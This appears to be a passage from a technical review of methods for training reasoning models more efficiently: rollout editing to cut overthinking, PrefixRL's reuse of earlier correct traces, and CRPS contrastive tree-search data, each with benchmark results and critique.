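Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) brought retrospective revision into reinforcement learning in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. They noticed that early in training, right answers repeated their result slightly more often than wrong answers to the same question. GRPO rewards the whole trace, including the repetition, so the model repeats itself more as training continues.

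Their method finds the first sentence at which a program can extract the right answer. In the rectangle trace, that is step 4, which ends in √58. The program then prompts the model for its final answer from there, moving forward one sentence at a time if the model doesn't give one. The edited trace stops at the first point where this works, so it omits the closing check in step 5. Training scores the edited trace 1, a correct but unedited trace 0 and a wrong trace −1. The method excludes the original trace's shared beginning from the update, so that training doesn't penalize good reasoning for what came after it.

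Editing cut thinking tokens by 28%, 22% and 25% in Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, while average accuracy changed by +0.4, +0.2 and −1.0 points. Every method tested lowered the largest model's score, and editing lowered it least. The models were trained only on mathematics, but their reasoning also became 23% to 30% shorter on graduate-level science questions and 8% to 17% shorter on programming problems, with little change in accuracy. Retro-Search has no comparable evidence outside mathematics.

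For comparison, a length penalty taken from Kimi k1.5 saved only 2% to 6% and lowered accuracy on all three models. DLER's length penalty saved 69%, so the savings from length penalties can vary widely. Wei, Shi and colleagues didn't test their method against DLER's hard limit, so we don't know which would work better on the same model.

Editing can also make a failed trace correct if the model reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one, because the edited trace ends before the switch. Retro-Search discards such traces before it starts. But editing can't restore a good idea that the model abandoned before the answer appeared.

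### Old traces as starting points

*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PrefixRL, a method that gives the model a problem and the first part of an old correct trace, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to finish from there. PrefixRL doesn't train the model on that first part.

Continuing from the opening steps of an old attempt addresses the main weakness of GRPO on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts from the start but once in four when it already has the key idea. A group of eight attempts then has a 0.8% chance of containing a right answer when the model starts from scratch and a 90% chance when it has the key idea. In some of the problems Setlur and colleagues examined, accuracy stayed near zero as they included more of the old attempt, then rose sharply once they included the decisive step.

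The PrefixRL experiment used 1,000 problems that its Llama model had failed in all of 512 attempts. Further sampling produced one correct trace for each. Cutting each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length gave 3,000 versions of the problems with partial solutions attached, and the model trained on these alongside the 1,000 originals. PrefixRL reached the same training score as the best alternative with half the compute, even counting the compute spent finding the correct traces. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025, another competition. The lead over the baselines grew with more attempts per problem, so the model was probably solving new problems and not only becoming more reliable on those it could already solve.

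The best alternative was fine-tuning on the same correct traces before reinforcement learning. It did worse partly because copying a small set of traces made the model's answers less varied, which gave reinforcement learning less to learn from. This is evidence against fine-tuning on Retro-Search's output before reinforcement learning, though revised traces might have a different effect.

Surprisingly, the skill carries over to problems without a head start. In one test, the model trained only on beginnings that often mentioned a certain theorem. It gradually stopped using that theorem and adopted a rarer approach that worked better, even when starting from scratch. Beginnings from a Qwen model also worked for Llama. PrefixRL still needs at least one correct trace per problem, and finding one for the hardest problems takes many samples. Tree search could in principle supply those traces,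 but Setlur and colleagues used independent samples.

### Learning from the failed branches of a tree

The methods so far start with a single trace. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Contrasts*, start with a finished search tree and try to use the branches that most researchers discard. Their method, Contrastive Reasoning Path Synthesis (CRPS), has five stages:

1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct runs MCTS on about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH.
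2. The program takes the shortest correct path as the good example.
3. It pairs this with a worse path. This can be a longer correct path or a wrong one, and wrong paths that received more visits are likelier to be chosen, because the search found them tempting.
4. A stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, finds where the two paths diverge and explains why one did better.
5. The stronger model writes a new solution that follows the better strategy and avoids the mistake. The program keeps it if the answer is right.

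For the rectangle, the wrong path might assume the shape is a square and get √50. The new solution would then use the identity and perhaps explain why the sides can't be equal.

Liu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on the results and averaged six maths tests. With 60,000 CRPS examples it scored 52.0%, compared with 48.3% for 590,000 examples from rejection sampling, or 90% less data for a better score. (The abstract calls this a 20-fold reduction, but that figure belongs to the 30,000-example version, which scored 50.4%.)

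The comparison is weaker evidence for CRPS than it seems, because the large dataset was mostly redundant. In the paper's own ablations, 30,000 ordinary traces from the trees scored 47.7%, only 0.6 points below the score with 590,000. Most of the saving in data therefore didn't require contrasting good and bad paths. The source of the large set is also unclear. According to the paper, its main baselines used the same pool of tree paths, but ten rollouts on 15,000 problems would give only 150,000 paths.

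The ablations with 30,000 examples are the more convincing part, since the amount of data is fixed.

| Training data | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| Plain MCTS traces | 47.7 |
| Good path rewritten without a bad one for comparison | 47.5 |
| Good path contrasted with a random bad one | 48.3 |
| Full CRPS | 50.4 |

Rewriting by gpt-5-mini didn't help by itself, so the gain isn't simply distillation from a stronger model. The bad path has to be one that the search visited often. This supports using a tree, because visit counts show which mistakes the model is prone to make. Independent samples might show the same thing, since such mistakes should appear in many of them, but the paper doesn't test contrasts between independent samples.

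CRPS also scored 1.6 points higher than 89,000 examples from an OpenThoughts dataset, but only on MATH and GSM8K, the sources of its training problems. Its advantage over plain MCTS data on unfamiliar tests is uncertain because CRPS scored 40.3% and the paper gives two different scores for the MCTS data, 38.4% and 32.4%. The 38.4% figure fits the overall average of 47.7% and would make the lead about two points.

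The students were also older models that did not produce long reasoning traces. The best of them solved 58.2% of MATH, while R1-distill-7B solves over 90%. It is unclear whether contrasts from a search tree would improve a model that already writes long traces and corrects its own mistakes.

Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples took 10 GPU-hours instead of 192, and Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate that training two models saves enough compute to offset the extra work of making the data. Such claims are hard to compare across papers. In their survey of tree search, Wei, Zhang and colleagues call for a standard way to report compute. They also describe a design that could combine the ideas here: a tree in which every node is a complete solution and every branch is a revision of it. Such a search could return to an ending it had rejected, which Retro-Search can't do.
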